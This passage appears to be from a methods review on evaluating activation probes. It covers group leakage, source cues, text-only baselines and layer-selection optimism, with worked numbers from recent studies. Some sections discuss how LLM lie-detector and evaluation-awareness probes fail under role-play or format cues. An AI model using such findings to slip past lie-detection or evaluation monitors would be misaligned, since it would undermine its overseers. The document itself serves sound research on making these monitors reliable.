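In a balanced group, the share of an example's siblings that have the same label as it does is 0 for a pair, 33% for a group of four, 44% for ten and 49.5% for a hundred. Balance alone makes siblings more likely to have the opposite label, and this effect weakens as groups get larger. The correlation ρ between the labels of two different members of the same group describes both this case and the case where all siblings have the same label, for which ρ is 1. In a balanced group of *m* examples, labels coded as +1 and −1 add up to zero, so the square of their sum is also zero. That square is *m* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ on average, which gives ρ = −1/(*m* − 1). A probe that carries labels over from siblings scores too high when ρ is positive and too low when it is negative.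 If labels are no more alike within groups than between them, ρ is zero and knowing the group doesn't help.

Examples can also be grouped by a word they share, such as "India" in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum, about XOR features. The XOR of two features is present when exactly one of them is. Suppose ten statements in a dataset mention India, five with each label, so the word doesn't predict the label overall. If a positive one goes into the test set, four positives and five negatives remain for training. The word now weakly predicts the opposite of the held-out example's label, so a probe can learn a slight negative weight for anything that marks "India" and apply it to that example. The effect is weak, but a linear probe for an XOR may have nothing stronger to use, because no linear rule can compute the XOR of two features from those features alone.

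Some benchmarks have this structure by design. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that are supposed to check a text against a written rule. Its benchmark crosses two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the label by itself. If the first scenario breaks the first rule and complies with the second, the second scenario does the reverse. Each case therefore shares its rule with one case and its scenario with another, both of which have the opposite label, and it shares neither with the one case that has the same label. Splitting such a block by row would push scores below chance, so all four cases have to stay in the same set.

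Flipping a probe's output turns an AUROC of 0.09 into 0.91, but the flipped probe would be useless on statements about new people, so the low score isn't a truth signal with its sign reversed. The flipped probe wouldn't even work on new statements about the same people, because it relies on the quota of two true and two false statements per person. Without that quota, a run of false statements about Marie Curie doesn't make the next one true. A partial effect is harder to notice. If a probe detects truth fairly well and siblings lower its score, the result may be an unremarkable 0.7, which looks like a weak signal rather than a faulty split.

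### Measured effects of a row split

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, reports a below-chance score from data of this kind. The probe was meant to detect when a passage contradicts what a language model learned in training. Its training data came from NQ-Swap, a collection of questions with passages in which the correct answer has been replaced with something of the same type, such as another person's name. Each question supplied two examples, one with the conflict and one without. Yen recorded 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt and trained a separate logistic regression for each layer.

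With a row split, the layer-8 probe had a held-out accuracy of 0.244. When Yen kept both versions of a question on the same side, accuracy at that layer was 0.56, and the best layer reached about 0.88. If researchers hold out a fifth of the rows, 80% of the test rows have their partner in training. A rule that copied the label of the most similar training row would get all of these wrong and half of the others right, so its accuracy would be about 0.10. The layer-8 probe's 0.244 lies between 0.10 and 0.56, which suggests that it relied heavily on the partners but not exclusively. Flipping its output would have given an apparent accuracy of 0.756 at a layer where the real signal is barely above chance.

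Errors in the other direction make a detector look better than it is. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured one such error on ScientistQA, a benchmark whose questions ask a model to choose between two scientists. The detectors predicted whether the model's answer was correct. The benchmark has several questions about the same person. The main Llama dataset has 1,077 questions in 335 groups, or about three per person.

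They compared two detectors. The first, modelled on earlier work by Aiersilan, is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can learn curved boundaries. It reads the model's hidden state at a middle layer. The second, their own method, blanks out words in the question, records how the model's preference between the two candidates changes, and feeds 127 features into a heavily penalised logistic regression. Forty-seven of the features are scores and changes in scores, and the rest are principal components of hidden states. The table gives AUROCs for splits that keep each person's questions together and for splits that assign questions at random. "Known facts" refers to the questions for which a separate check showed that the model had the relevant knowledge.

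| Model and questions | MLP, grouped by person | MLP, random | Perturbation method, grouped by person | Perturbation method, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known facts | 0.765 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Llama, all questions | 0.626 | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Mistral, known facts | 0.681 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Mistral, all questions | 0.585 | 0.788 | 0.739 | 0.789 |
| Qwen, known facts | 0.713 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.887 |
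| Qwen, all questions | 0.565 | 0.783 | 0.720 | 0.768 |

The random split raised the MLP's AUROC by 0.14 to 0.22 and the perturbation method's by 0.01 to 0.05. It also changed which method looked better. For Mistral on known facts, the MLP was ahead by 0.02 with a random split but behind by 0.14 with a grouped one. A researcher using only random splits might reasonably have concluded that the MLP, the simpler detector, was as good as the perturbation method.

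The paper reports two different gains for the MLP with Llama on known facts. In its table, where each row holds the model, layer, preprocessing and probe fixed, the AUROC rises from 0.765 with the grouped split to 0.904 with the random one. In its text, the starting value is 0.730. That is also the MLP's grouped score in the paper's main results, so it probably comes from a different protocol, and the table's gain of 0.139 is the better estimate of the split's effect. Even that comparison is imperfect, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, because the grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation and the random ones from single held-out sets. According to the text, the audit was also not completed for Mistral and Qwen, although the table has rows for both, so the Llama rows are the safest to rely on.

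Another experiment in the paper supports the grouped scores. Tong and colleagues trained both detectors on the known-facts questions for Llama and tested them, unchanged, on 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The perturbation method had an AUROC of 0.931 and the MLP 0.677. The subject matter changed too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of testing on new people, but 0.904 would have been a badly misleading estimate of the MLP's performance here.

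*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an earlier paper by Kirin. Both papers probe a language model that runs the same layers several times for every token. In the earlier paper, Kirin built several rows from each source item and then split the rows at random, so rows from the same item ended up in both the training and test sets, which inflated the results. A second error inflated them further. The probe compared two candidate answers, and the preferred answer always came first in testing, so the probe could score well by favouring the first position. In the new paper, Kirin splits the data by question, checks in code that no question has answers in both sets, and scores each pair in both orders.

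Splitting by question works only if the dataset identifies questions correctly. In one of Kirin's datasets, 195 mathematics items had identifiers built from row numbers that restarted for each subject, so the same identifiers appeared on both sides of the split. A probe that picked the best of several candidate answers was right 66.9% of the time on that split and 62.7% of the time after Kirin removed the items. Random picking would be right 28% of the time. Not all of the drop is due to leakage, because Kirin also changed the treatment of ties, which lowered scores by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. Removing items may also have changed the difficulty of the test.

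### Overlap without a measurable effect

In other studies, versions of the same item appeared in both the training and test sets, but separating them barely changed the score. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained probes to detect errors in a chain of arithmetic steps. They generated 500 base problems, each with a clean version and one to three versions in which they had corrupted an earlier answer, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. They first used ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which could put the clean version of a problem in the training set and a corrupted version in the test set. They then repeated the evaluation with all versions of a problem in the same fold.

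Across five model configurations, AUROCs ranged from 0.991 to 0.997 with ordinary splits and from 0.992 to 0.998 with grouped splits, and no configuration changed by more than 0.003. Because the clean and corrupted versions of an item have opposite labels, an ordinary split should lower the score if it has any effect. Four of the five configurations did score slightly higher with grouping, but the differences were no larger than the variation between folds.

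Sadhu and colleagues checked whether their training and test cases involved the same rules. Their probe takes the difference between the mean activations of compliant and violating texts, and they tested it mainly on a benchmark of regulatory cases from 20 domains. They had split the data by case, and 68% of the test cases shared a rule with the training set. The AUROC was 0.962 with that overlap and 0.956 without it, a difference they treat as no change. A single figure for so many domains can't rule out a larger change in one of them, particularly in a small domain.

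No experiment in these studies varies one factor at a time, so any explanation of the different outcomes is partly conjecture. A good candidate is the strength of the signal common across items. Goel and colleagues' probes separate clean from corrupted problems almost perfectly even when every test problem is new. A single direction then fits nearly all the training examples, so those from the same item as a test example can do little to raise or lower the score. At Yen's layer 8, by contrast, the probe's accuracy on new questions is only 0.56, so training examples from the same question can dominate the score.

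The probe's capacity probably matters too. ScientistQA gives the best evidence, because the MLP and the perturbation method were tested on the same questions, people and labels, yet the MLP gained about 15 times as much from the random split for Llama on known facts. However, the two methods differ in their features as well as their classifiers. The MLP takes as input a hidden state that may well identify the scientist, while many of the perturbation method's features describe how the model's preference changes. Training a penalised logistic regression on the MLP's input would show which difference is responsible. Linear probes can also benefit from leakage, as the layer-8 result shows.

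Siblings can affect a probe's score only through something the probe responds to. Sadhu and colleagues found that deleting the governing rule, or replacing it with another, left their probe's detection accuracy unchanged. If the probe ignores the rule, having seen the same rule in training can hardly help it. On this reading, the lack of leakage results from the probe's insensitivity to the rule, which is the defect the paper is about. Rules also apply to both compliant and violating cases, so knowing the rule may not help much in predicting the label.

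When siblings tend to have the same label, larger groups inflate the score more, because a test example is more likely to have siblings in training and the probe has more evidence about each group. When a group has equal numbers of each label, holding out one example leaves more of the opposite label among the group's remaining training examples. This imbalance is greatest in pairs and shrinks as groups grow. A row split can therefore push a score furthest below chance with pairs that have opposite labels, which are very common in probe research.

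### Choosing what counts as a group

A grouped split prevents this leakage, but researchers have to decide which groups to keep whole. The choice depends on what will be new when someone uses the probe. If a monitor will be used on questions about people who are absent from the training data, all examples about the same person belong on the same side of the split. If it will be used on new questions about the same people, and labelled examples for each person are already available, a split within people measures the relevant performance, as long as the labels weren't deliberately balanced within each person.

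Groups often belong to larger groups. Goel and colleagues held out base problems, but 12 template functions had generated all 500 of them, about 42 per function, with numbers drawn from fixed lists. Two different base problems can therefore have the same wording and differ only in a price or a percentage. Their null result shows that having seen the same problem didn't matter, but not how the probe would do on a new template. They also held out whole types of error, training on four of the five and testing on the fifth. AUROCs stayed above 0.91 for every model and error type, and the averages per model ranged from 0.968 to 0.996. For some models, the type of error evidently mattered more than the specific problem.

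Researchers can group their data and still put versions of the same item in both the training and test sets. For example, GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics, turns questions from an older benchmark, GSM8K, into templates whose names and numbers can vary. It also includes harder versions with one or two extra clauses. If researchers split by template and count each version as a separate template, they can train a probe on a question and test it on the same question with an extra clause. Grouping by the original GSM8K question prevents this. More generally, it is safe to group examples by the earliest item they share as a source, at least when future inputs will not come from that item.

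Sometimes examples can be grouped in two ways, with neither grouping nested inside the other. Suppose each person in the running example has a true and a false statement about their birthplace, and a true and a false one about a prize. Splitting the data by person leaves both sentence patterns in both the training and test sets. To test on new people and a new pattern at once, the researchers could train on the 480 birthplace statements about 240 people and test on the 120 prize statements about the other 60. They would have to leave out the remaining 600 statements, because each would share a person or a pattern with the other set wherever they put it. Testing on new people and on a new pattern separately wastes less data and shows which of the two causes a drop in performance.

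An example may also belong to several groups of the same kind. A ScientistQA question involves two scientists, so it is related to every other question about either of them. To keep related examples together, researchers can link any two that share a person and treat each connected set as one group. If there are many links, though, nearly the whole dataset may end up in one group. Researchers then have to either ignore the weaker links or write new test items that don't have them. Most studies of statements about countries, for example, would have to ignore links based on a shared word like "India".

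However the groups are defined, none should be split between any of the five sets, not just training and test. Yen concludes that held-out accuracy from a row split should not be used to choose a layer, because the leak distorts that accuracy. For the same reason, Kirin grouped by question in the cross-validation used to choose the number of principal components and the penalty strength. Randomly assigning whole groups can leave one set with too few positives, so Tong and colleagues used a splitter that keeps groups whole while balancing the labels across folds as well as it can.

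Examples from the same item can also be useful when they are all in the test set. A probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct can do well on new questions just by recognizing which ones are hard, and a grouped split doesn't prevent that. Kirin's probe reads the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before the model has stated an answer, and had an AUROC of 0.758 on a set of logic questions. On 1,164 further questions, a baseline that used the model's confidence and simple features of the question did about as well as the probe. Kirin then controlled for difficulty by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same held-out question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs, but there were only 73 pairs, from 43 questions.

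## When training and test examples come from the same source

Suppose the researchers split the 1,200 statements by person, but copied the true ones from an encyclopedia and had a language model write the false ones. If the encyclopedia's sentences are longer and have more commas, a probe can separate the classes by length and punctuation. This can work equally well for people absent from the training set, because their statements came from the same two sources. The test score correctly estimates how well the probe would do on more statements made this way. But it isn't evidence that the probe detects truth, and it may be far too high for false statements from any other source.

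A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the activations contain two independent signals with equal spread within each class. The true and false statements differ by *t* standard deviations on truth and by *c* on a cue such as length. With plenty of training data, a linear probe weights each signal by its difference, which gives these distances between the classes:

- same source: √(t² + c²)
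- new source, cue unrelated to truth: t²/√(t² + c²)
- new source, cue reversed: (t² − c²)/√(t² + c²)

With t = 1 and c = 2, the distances are 2.24, 0.45 and −1.34. The earlier formula for normal distributions, Φ(d/√2), gives AUROCs of 0.94, 0.62 and 0.17. A probe that used only the truth signal would have an AUROC of 0.76 in all three cases. The cue therefore raises the score on the original source and lowers it elsewhere. A score well below chance suggests that the new data reverse a cue the probe relies on.

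### Cues left by the way researchers collect data

Such cues are common when the two classes reach the dataset by different routes. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which texts people prefer in 42 tasks, one of which was to tell finalists in the *New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest from other entries. The finalists came from the magazine's own website service and had curly quotation marks, while the other entries came from a research platform and had straight ones or none. A probe on text embeddings (vectors that each summarise a whole text) had an AUROC of 0.996, even though all captions from one contest were in the same set. The AUROC fell to 0.730 after the researchers standardised quotation marks and dashes in both classes.

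Even the score of 0.730 was too high. Spangher and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same captions, using counts of either words or short character sequences. The character version had an AUROC of up to 0.667, compared with about 0.565 for the word version, which suggested that punctuation differed between finalists and other entries. Emoji, dollar signs and other characters, 24 kinds in all, appeared only in entries that weren't finalists, and 85% of finalists ended with a full stop, compared with 69% of the others. Once they had removed these differences too, both versions scored about 0.55 at separating finalists from captions that the public had rated highly but the editors had not chosen. These classifiers are simpler than the embedding probe, so the probe may score higher than 0.55 after the same cleaning.

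Other cues in the study came from transcription, dates and text generation. The team first used fans' transcripts for *Saturday Night Live* sketches that aired and automatic transcripts for sketches that were cut. A character-based classifier scored 0.73 on these, and 0.55 once the same software had transcribed both groups. In the Reddit data, posts that moderators removed covered eleven months, while the posts they kept covered at most six days in each community, so names in the news could give away the label. Collecting kept posts from the full eleven months lowered the character-based score from 0.806 to 0.760 for the humour communities, and the full model's score by only 0.02 to 0.03. In a set of court cases, a language model used to extract the facts invented them for some forms that contained none. In a hand-checked sample of 20, it did this five times, four of them for cases with a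 positive label.

Research on evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents that someone is testing it, usually relies on data with a version of this problem. Researchers often train these probes to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chats. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that the two also differ in format, since many benchmark questions follow rigid templates such as multiple choice. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that surface form largely predicts the labels in the data used to score such probes, and that a direction built to contain no information about evaluation still recovers much of each published score.

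In the same paper, directions built from separate halves of the items under one framing of the concept agree with each other far better than directions built under different framings. Dividing the items therefore makes a direction look stable even when it depends on the wording of the prompt.

### Lie detectors under role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier designs of linear probe on data where the usual cues were absent or reversed. They asked three language models factual yes/no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. After human review, they had 8,916 responses from 15 characters. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as the default assistant, even if it was sincere for the character.

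Most earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. But in that setup, the system prompt alone predicts the label perfectly. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt. They also built three smaller tests in which the truth conflicts with a possible cue. In the compliance test, for example, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so only the false answer follows the bracket instruction.

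The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, for five earlier probes and a new one that the team trained.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts following an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
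| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe: statements plus questions the model must answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Putting both answers after one prompt removes a cue, but it also makes the true answer less likely than the false one and contrary to the prompt. A probe that had learned to associate truth with likelihood or compliance should therefore score below chance, as two of the five do. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that these associations explain at least part of the failures. The compliance test can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two probes that barely changed when the answers shared a prompt had the lowest compliance scores of the five.

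The new probe's training data include questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer, which separates truth from both likelihood and obedience. Its perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising, and its 0.976 on the role-play answers is better evidence because those characters were not in its training data. Other cues may remain after the known ones are removed. For another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests of specific cues but had an AUROC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

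How serious these failures are depends partly on the definition of a lie. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs is wrong by the team's definition, but it might be right for someone who wants to know whether a speaker, real or imagined, is sincere. The compliance test doesn't depend on the definition, because it involves no character and the sum is incorrect either way.

### Holding out whole datasets and generators

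Researchers can fix this directly by setting one source aside before fitting the basis and using it only to test the frozen probe. They repeat this for each source and report every score, because an average can hide a complete failure on one source. If language models wrote the text, researchers can hold out all the text from one model. Each held-out source needs examples of both classes. In the example at the start of this section, holding out the encyclopedia would leave no false statements in the test set.

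Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained probes for the language model Gemma 2 to detect whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used 2,000 training examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them. On other SQuAD examples, ordinary linear probes were right about 90% of the time, and the best single sparse autoencoder latents about 80%.

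They then tested both on four other datasets. At layer 31, both did well on equations, some of which contained an unknown variable. A few latents matched the linear probe on IDK, a set of SQuAD-style questions, but performance was poor on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The linear probe also did badly on questions about the age of a film star or an invented person. Its scores on the new datasets varied widely across ten random samples of the training data, so a single run could have looked like either a success or a failure.

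Testing on five rewordings of the SQuAD prompt made little difference to either method. All five versions still contained SQuAD's passages and questions, so a researcher who changed only the template would have concluded that the probes were robust.

A failure on a new dataset doesn't prove that the probe relied on a superficial cue. A question can be unanswerable because it asks about an invented film star or because a sentence is missing from the passage, and a network might represent these two cases differently. Training a second probe on the held-out dataset helps to interpret the failure. Heindrich and colleagues found latents with over 80% accuracy on each dataset when they searched on that dataset directly. The information was therefore available in every case, but the latents that worked best on SQuAD were often not the ones that worked on the other datasets.

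*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) made a similar comparison for three concepts that a company might want to monitor. Each concept covers four to six kinds of conversation, each from a different evaluation set. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind and tested them on the others, first with text that a language model had written for every kind, then with real samples.

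| Concept | Trained on the test distribution | Other kinds, generated text | Other kinds, real samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Reply harmful to a person | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

In the first column, a probe can detect all three concepts almost perfectly if its training data match the test data. On other kinds of data, scores were 0.11 to 0.21 lower for real samples than for generated text. One likely reason is that text from one generator has a common style, but the real samples may also be harder, and there were few of them for some kinds. If style is the reason, testing on generated text about a new topic will overestimate how well the probe transfers to real conversations.

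Holding out whole sources leaves less data for training and makes the estimate of the probe's performance less precise. A test on five datasets gives only five observations of how the probe handles a new source, however many examples each contains. It also can't reveal that a probe relies on a cue shared by all the sources. If the false statements in every available dataset are less probable under the language model than the true ones, a probe that tracks probability rather than truth will do well on every held-out dataset.

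### Matching the classes

Researchers can also remove the cue from the data. They first prepare both classes the same way, using the same transcription software, time period and text cleaning. Then they train a simple classifier on the text, inspect the features it weights most, and remove any unrelated to the concept. They repeat this until no more turn up. They have to apply each change to both classes, because cleaning only one creates a new difference. The captions show why one round may not be enough.

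Pairs work better when the concept allows them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a test and once as a user's request, with style, length and topic matched. In three of Checkervarty's four test sets for harmful replies, the same prompt appears with both a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that responds only to the prompt's topic scores 0.5. Both members of a pair still have to stay on the same side of any split, for the reasons given in the previous section.

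Where matching is impractical, researchers can include every combination of the concept and the cue. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses four groups of prompts, pairing each purpose (evaluation or deployment) with each format (benchmark or casual). A probe trained on such data should separate evaluation from deployment within each format if it responds to purpose, whereas a probe for format will separate benchmark from casual prompts regardless of purpose. Examples of the unusual combinations are hard to find. The paper uses opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue dataset, as its casual evaluations, and these may differ from real evaluations in ways other than format.

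Matching discards data and can make the task artificial. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared students' chat messages with messages written by language models. Because the two differed considerably in length, Laubrock cut every message to its first 25 words and dropped any that were shorter, which left only 61 human texts out of 300. Matching can also remove part of the concept. If careful writing is one reason editors like a caption, deleting all punctuation removes some legitimate evidence along with the artefact. Matching is also limited to the features researchers think of.

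### A text-only baseline beside the probe

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on surface features of the text, such as word counts, character sequences and length, instead of the network's activations. Researchers train it on the same examples, groups and splits as the probe and report the two scores together. This takes minutes on a laptop. If the baseline is at chance and the probe scores 0.9, those surface features can't explain the result. If both score 0.9, the probe may be using the surface features or the concept, and the comparison can't show which.

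*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows why subtracting the baseline from a probe's score does not isolate the network's contribution. Braun wanted to detect contamination, which occurs when a language model's training data include the benchmark later used to test it. The probe is meant to separate suspect items from items that the model has never seen. The baseline uses token embeddings taken before any layer has processed them, character sequences, surface statistics such as length, and the probability of the text under a different model.

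Braun first subtracted the baseline's accuracy from the probe's at each layer and took the largest difference. He tested this on simulated, uncontaminated data, where the statistical test should have given a false positive about 5% of the time. The false positive rate was 3% with 96 features in the baseline, but 98.8% with 1,200. A larger baseline has more weights to learn from the same examples, so its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 and the probe's apparent advantage grew. A researcher could therefore produce false evidence of contamination by adding features to the baseline.

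His replacement looks at how accuracy changes with depth:

T = Σ w(ℓ) · [A(ℓ) − P(ℓ)]

*A(ℓ)* is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ, and the weights *w(ℓ)* add up to zero, so subtracting the same baseline from every layer's accuracy does not change *T*. *P(ℓ)* is a placebo, the accuracy of a probe that separates two groups of unseen items. Braun forms these groups using a surface feature such as length and chooses them to be about as easy to separate at the embedding layer as the suspect and unseen items are. The placebo therefore estimates how accuracy would change with depth if the suspect and unseen items differed only in surface features.

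On WikiMIA, a standard dataset for this problem, the text-only baseline was right about 86% of the time. Its two classes are Wikipedia texts from before and after a cutoff date, so they differ in topic. Braun's method returns no result on such data, because no correction can be trusted when the text alone predicts the class so well. The baseline was also tested on pairs of sets from the Pile, a public text collection, with one set used to train the models and the other held out. It scored between 49% and 52% on these pairs, and the probe detected no contamination.

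He also tested a model whose training data included a random part of a benchmark, repeated 7 or 50 times. Because the split was random, the two sets were equivalent as text, and the baseline again scored about 51%. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, meaning that a result this extreme would be rare without contamination. But the placebo depends on a random choice of items, and its contribution to *T* varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as *T* itself varies by chance when the placebo is fixed. Including that variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, so none of the four tests detected the known contamination.

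The baseline was therefore much more useful for deciding which datasets could support a conclusion than as a number to subtract. It also covers only the features researchers include. For example, word counts wouldn't reveal that a lie detector responds to obedience, because whether an answer obeys depends on how it relates to the instruction.

### Leakage, spurious correlation or distribution shift

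Researchers use different names for this problem. Spangher and colleagues call the quotation marks a leak. von Klinski and colleagues call the link between truth and obedience a spurious correlation, and Braun describes the difference between the two halves of WikiMIA as distribution shift. Kapoor and Narayanan's broad definition of leakage, which includes test sets from the wrong distribution, covers all three cases.

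The argument for the broad definition is that the practical result is the same, since in both cases a researcher reports a high score and the probe then does worse than the score suggested. The argument against it is that nothing has leaked between the sets, because the test examples were new. The score is an unbiased estimate for data from that source, and splitting the same data better would not change it. Spangher and colleagues use the broad term but still clean their data in two passes, one for cues and one for overlap between sets. In their news-homepage data, balancing the topics removed a cue but left the leakage between examples from the same snapshot of a page.

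A spurious correlation is a possible cause of failure, while a distribution shift is a difference between datasets that may expose it. Heindrich and colleagues' probes may have failed on some datasets because answerability takes different forms there, rather than because SQuAD contained a spurious cue.

A cue shared by the training and test examples undermines the claims that the network represents the concept and that the probe will work on other text, but not the claim that the probe can sort new examples from the same source. It also affects comparisons between probes if one relies on the cue more than another. In von Klinski and colleagues' first test, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.901 and the probe trained on statements in a chat scored 0.899. When both answers followed the same prompt, the probes scored 0.328 and 0.885.

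Some conclusions hold even when a text-only baseline performs very well. Laubrock found that probes and word-based classifiers both distinguished human from AI texts well, while the models' own answers did not. His argument requires only that the information be available to the model, so the baseline's success supports it. The same scores would be weak evidence that the models have a general concept of AI authorship.

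## Choosing the layer, method and settings

In the running example, the researchers use the selection set to choose among 32 probes, one per layer. If they used the test set instead, selection optimism would inflate the winner's score, even if they had kept every test statement and its siblings out of training. The same applies to choosing a classifier, a penalty strength or a token position by test score. The error can be negligible or large enough to reverse a conclusion, depending mainly on how noisy the scores are and how much the candidates differ.

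### The expected maximum of noisy scores

Suppose the probes at all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the researchers test them on 100 true and 100 false statements about different people. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.031.

Write the score of layer *i* as θ + σzᵢ, where θ is the true AUROC, σ the standard error and zᵢ a random error with mean 0 and variance 1. If the errors are normal and independent, the best of *k* layers has the expected score

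E[best score] = θ + σ · m(k)

Here m(k) is the expected maximum of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four draws and 2.07 for 32. The best of the 32 layers therefore scores about 0.80 + 2.07 × 0.031 ≈ 0.865. The same layer would average 0.80 on fresh statements, so the selection optimism is 0.065.

Independent errors are unrealistic, however. Each layer of a language model adds an update to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers have similar activations, and probes trained on them tend to misjudge the same statements. Suppose the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ. Each error then splits into a part common to all layers and a part specific to one:

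zᵢ = √ρ · c + √(1 − ρ) · uᵢ

The common part *c* raises or lowers all 32 scores together. It has no influence on which layer wins, and it averages zero. Only the specific parts *u* compete, which gives

optimism = σ · √(1 − ρ) · m(k)

A correlation of 0.75 halves the optimism, so the best layer scores about 0.83, as would the best of four independent layers. The table gives the formula's results for other cases with the same 200 test statements.

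| Candidates | Independent errors | Correlation 0.75 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| 12 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| 32 | 0.065 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 480 | 0.095 | 0.047 | 0.021 |

Combining 32 layers with five penalty strengths and three token positions already gives 480 candidates. Yet going from 32 candidates to 480 raises the optimism by less than 50%. The similarity of the candidates and the size of the test set matter more. Test set size matters because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

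Real differences between layers also reduce the optimism. Take two layers whose true scores differ by δ, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the measured difference. The optimism is then

0.40 · s · exp(−δ²/2s²)

If one layer leads by 2*s*, selection optimism is only 14% of what it would be for equally good layers, because the same layer is selected almost every time. The optimism is largest when the candidates are nearly tied, in which case it hardly matters which one the researchers use.

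Claims about where in a network the information sits are more easily distorted than claims about how high the score is. If 12 layers are equally good and their errors are equally correlated, the last layer scores highest in only one study in 12 on average. In the other 11, a researcher who looks for the peak on the test set will wrongly find that an earlier layer is better than the last.

A separate selection set removes the bias from the test score, but researchers will sometimes pick the wrong layer. With 80 true and 80 false statements in the selection set, again treated as independent, the standard error of each layer's AUROC is about 0.035. If two layers have true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.78 and their errors have correlation 0.75, the researchers will pick the worse one about one time in five. Averaged over all outcomes, this lowers the true AUROC of the chosen layer by 0.004.

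### Measured effects of choosing the layer on test data

Choosing where to probe by test score would have raised the reported results a lot in a study of electroencephalogram (EEG) foundation models. These are networks pretrained on many recordings of the brain's electrical activity, taken through electrodes on the scalp. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) probed five public models and one of their own at successive stages between input and output. They reported the test score of the stage that did best on validation data, and used the highest test score only to measure how much choosing on test data would have added.

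They made this comparison on three benchmarks for six models, each with pretrained and random weights, which gives 36 cases. Choosing the stage on validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine cases, the earlier stage chosen on test data beat the output, but the one chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below it. For a model called LuMamba on a benchmark of Alzheimer's patients and healthy controls, the result went from 0.006 above the output to 0.139 below it.

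Results differ greatly between the benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. APAVA is the Alzheimer's benchmark, and the task in the other two is to identify which movement a person is imagining. Scores are AUROCs, except on BCI IV 2a, where they are accuracies.

| Benchmark | Test data | Average drop, pretrained weights | Average drop, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA | 159 five-second windows from four people | 0.101 | 0.049 |
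| BCI IV 2a | 1,152 windows from two people | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| Lee2019 | 2,600 windows, from people also in training | 0.017 | 0.005 |

APAVA accounts for about three quarters of the total. Its 159 windows are much less informative than 159 independent examples would be, because all windows from one person have the same label. If two of the four test subjects are patients, there are only four patient-control pairs to rank, and a stage's score can change a great deal depending on how it ranks one person. In the imagined-movement benchmarks, each person contributes windows of every class.

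Jeon and colleagues calculate each drop by subtracting the test score of the validation-chosen stage from the highest test score, so it can never be negative. The drop includes selection optimism, because luck can raise the highest test score, but also any real loss from choosing the stage on different people. APAVA's validation and test windows come from different people, and the stage that best separates one small group may do poorly on the other. The 0.034 drop is a fair measure of how much the reported number depends on the selection rule, but it probably overestimates how much the highest score exceeds the true performance of the stage that achieved it.

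Choosing on test data would also have exaggerated the benefit of pretraining over random weights by 0.026. The drop averaged 0.047 for pretrained models and 0.021 for random ones, so the optimism would not have cancelled in the comparison, even though both versions of a model have the same stages.

Some early peaks were real, because in 11 cases an intermediate stage still beat the output when it was chosen using validation data. The largest advantage was 0.202, for the team's own model on Lee2019, but the same model with random weights had an advantage of 0.183. The peak therefore came from the architecture rather than from what the model had learned. For this reason, Jeon and colleagues recommend plotting the random version next to the pretrained one.

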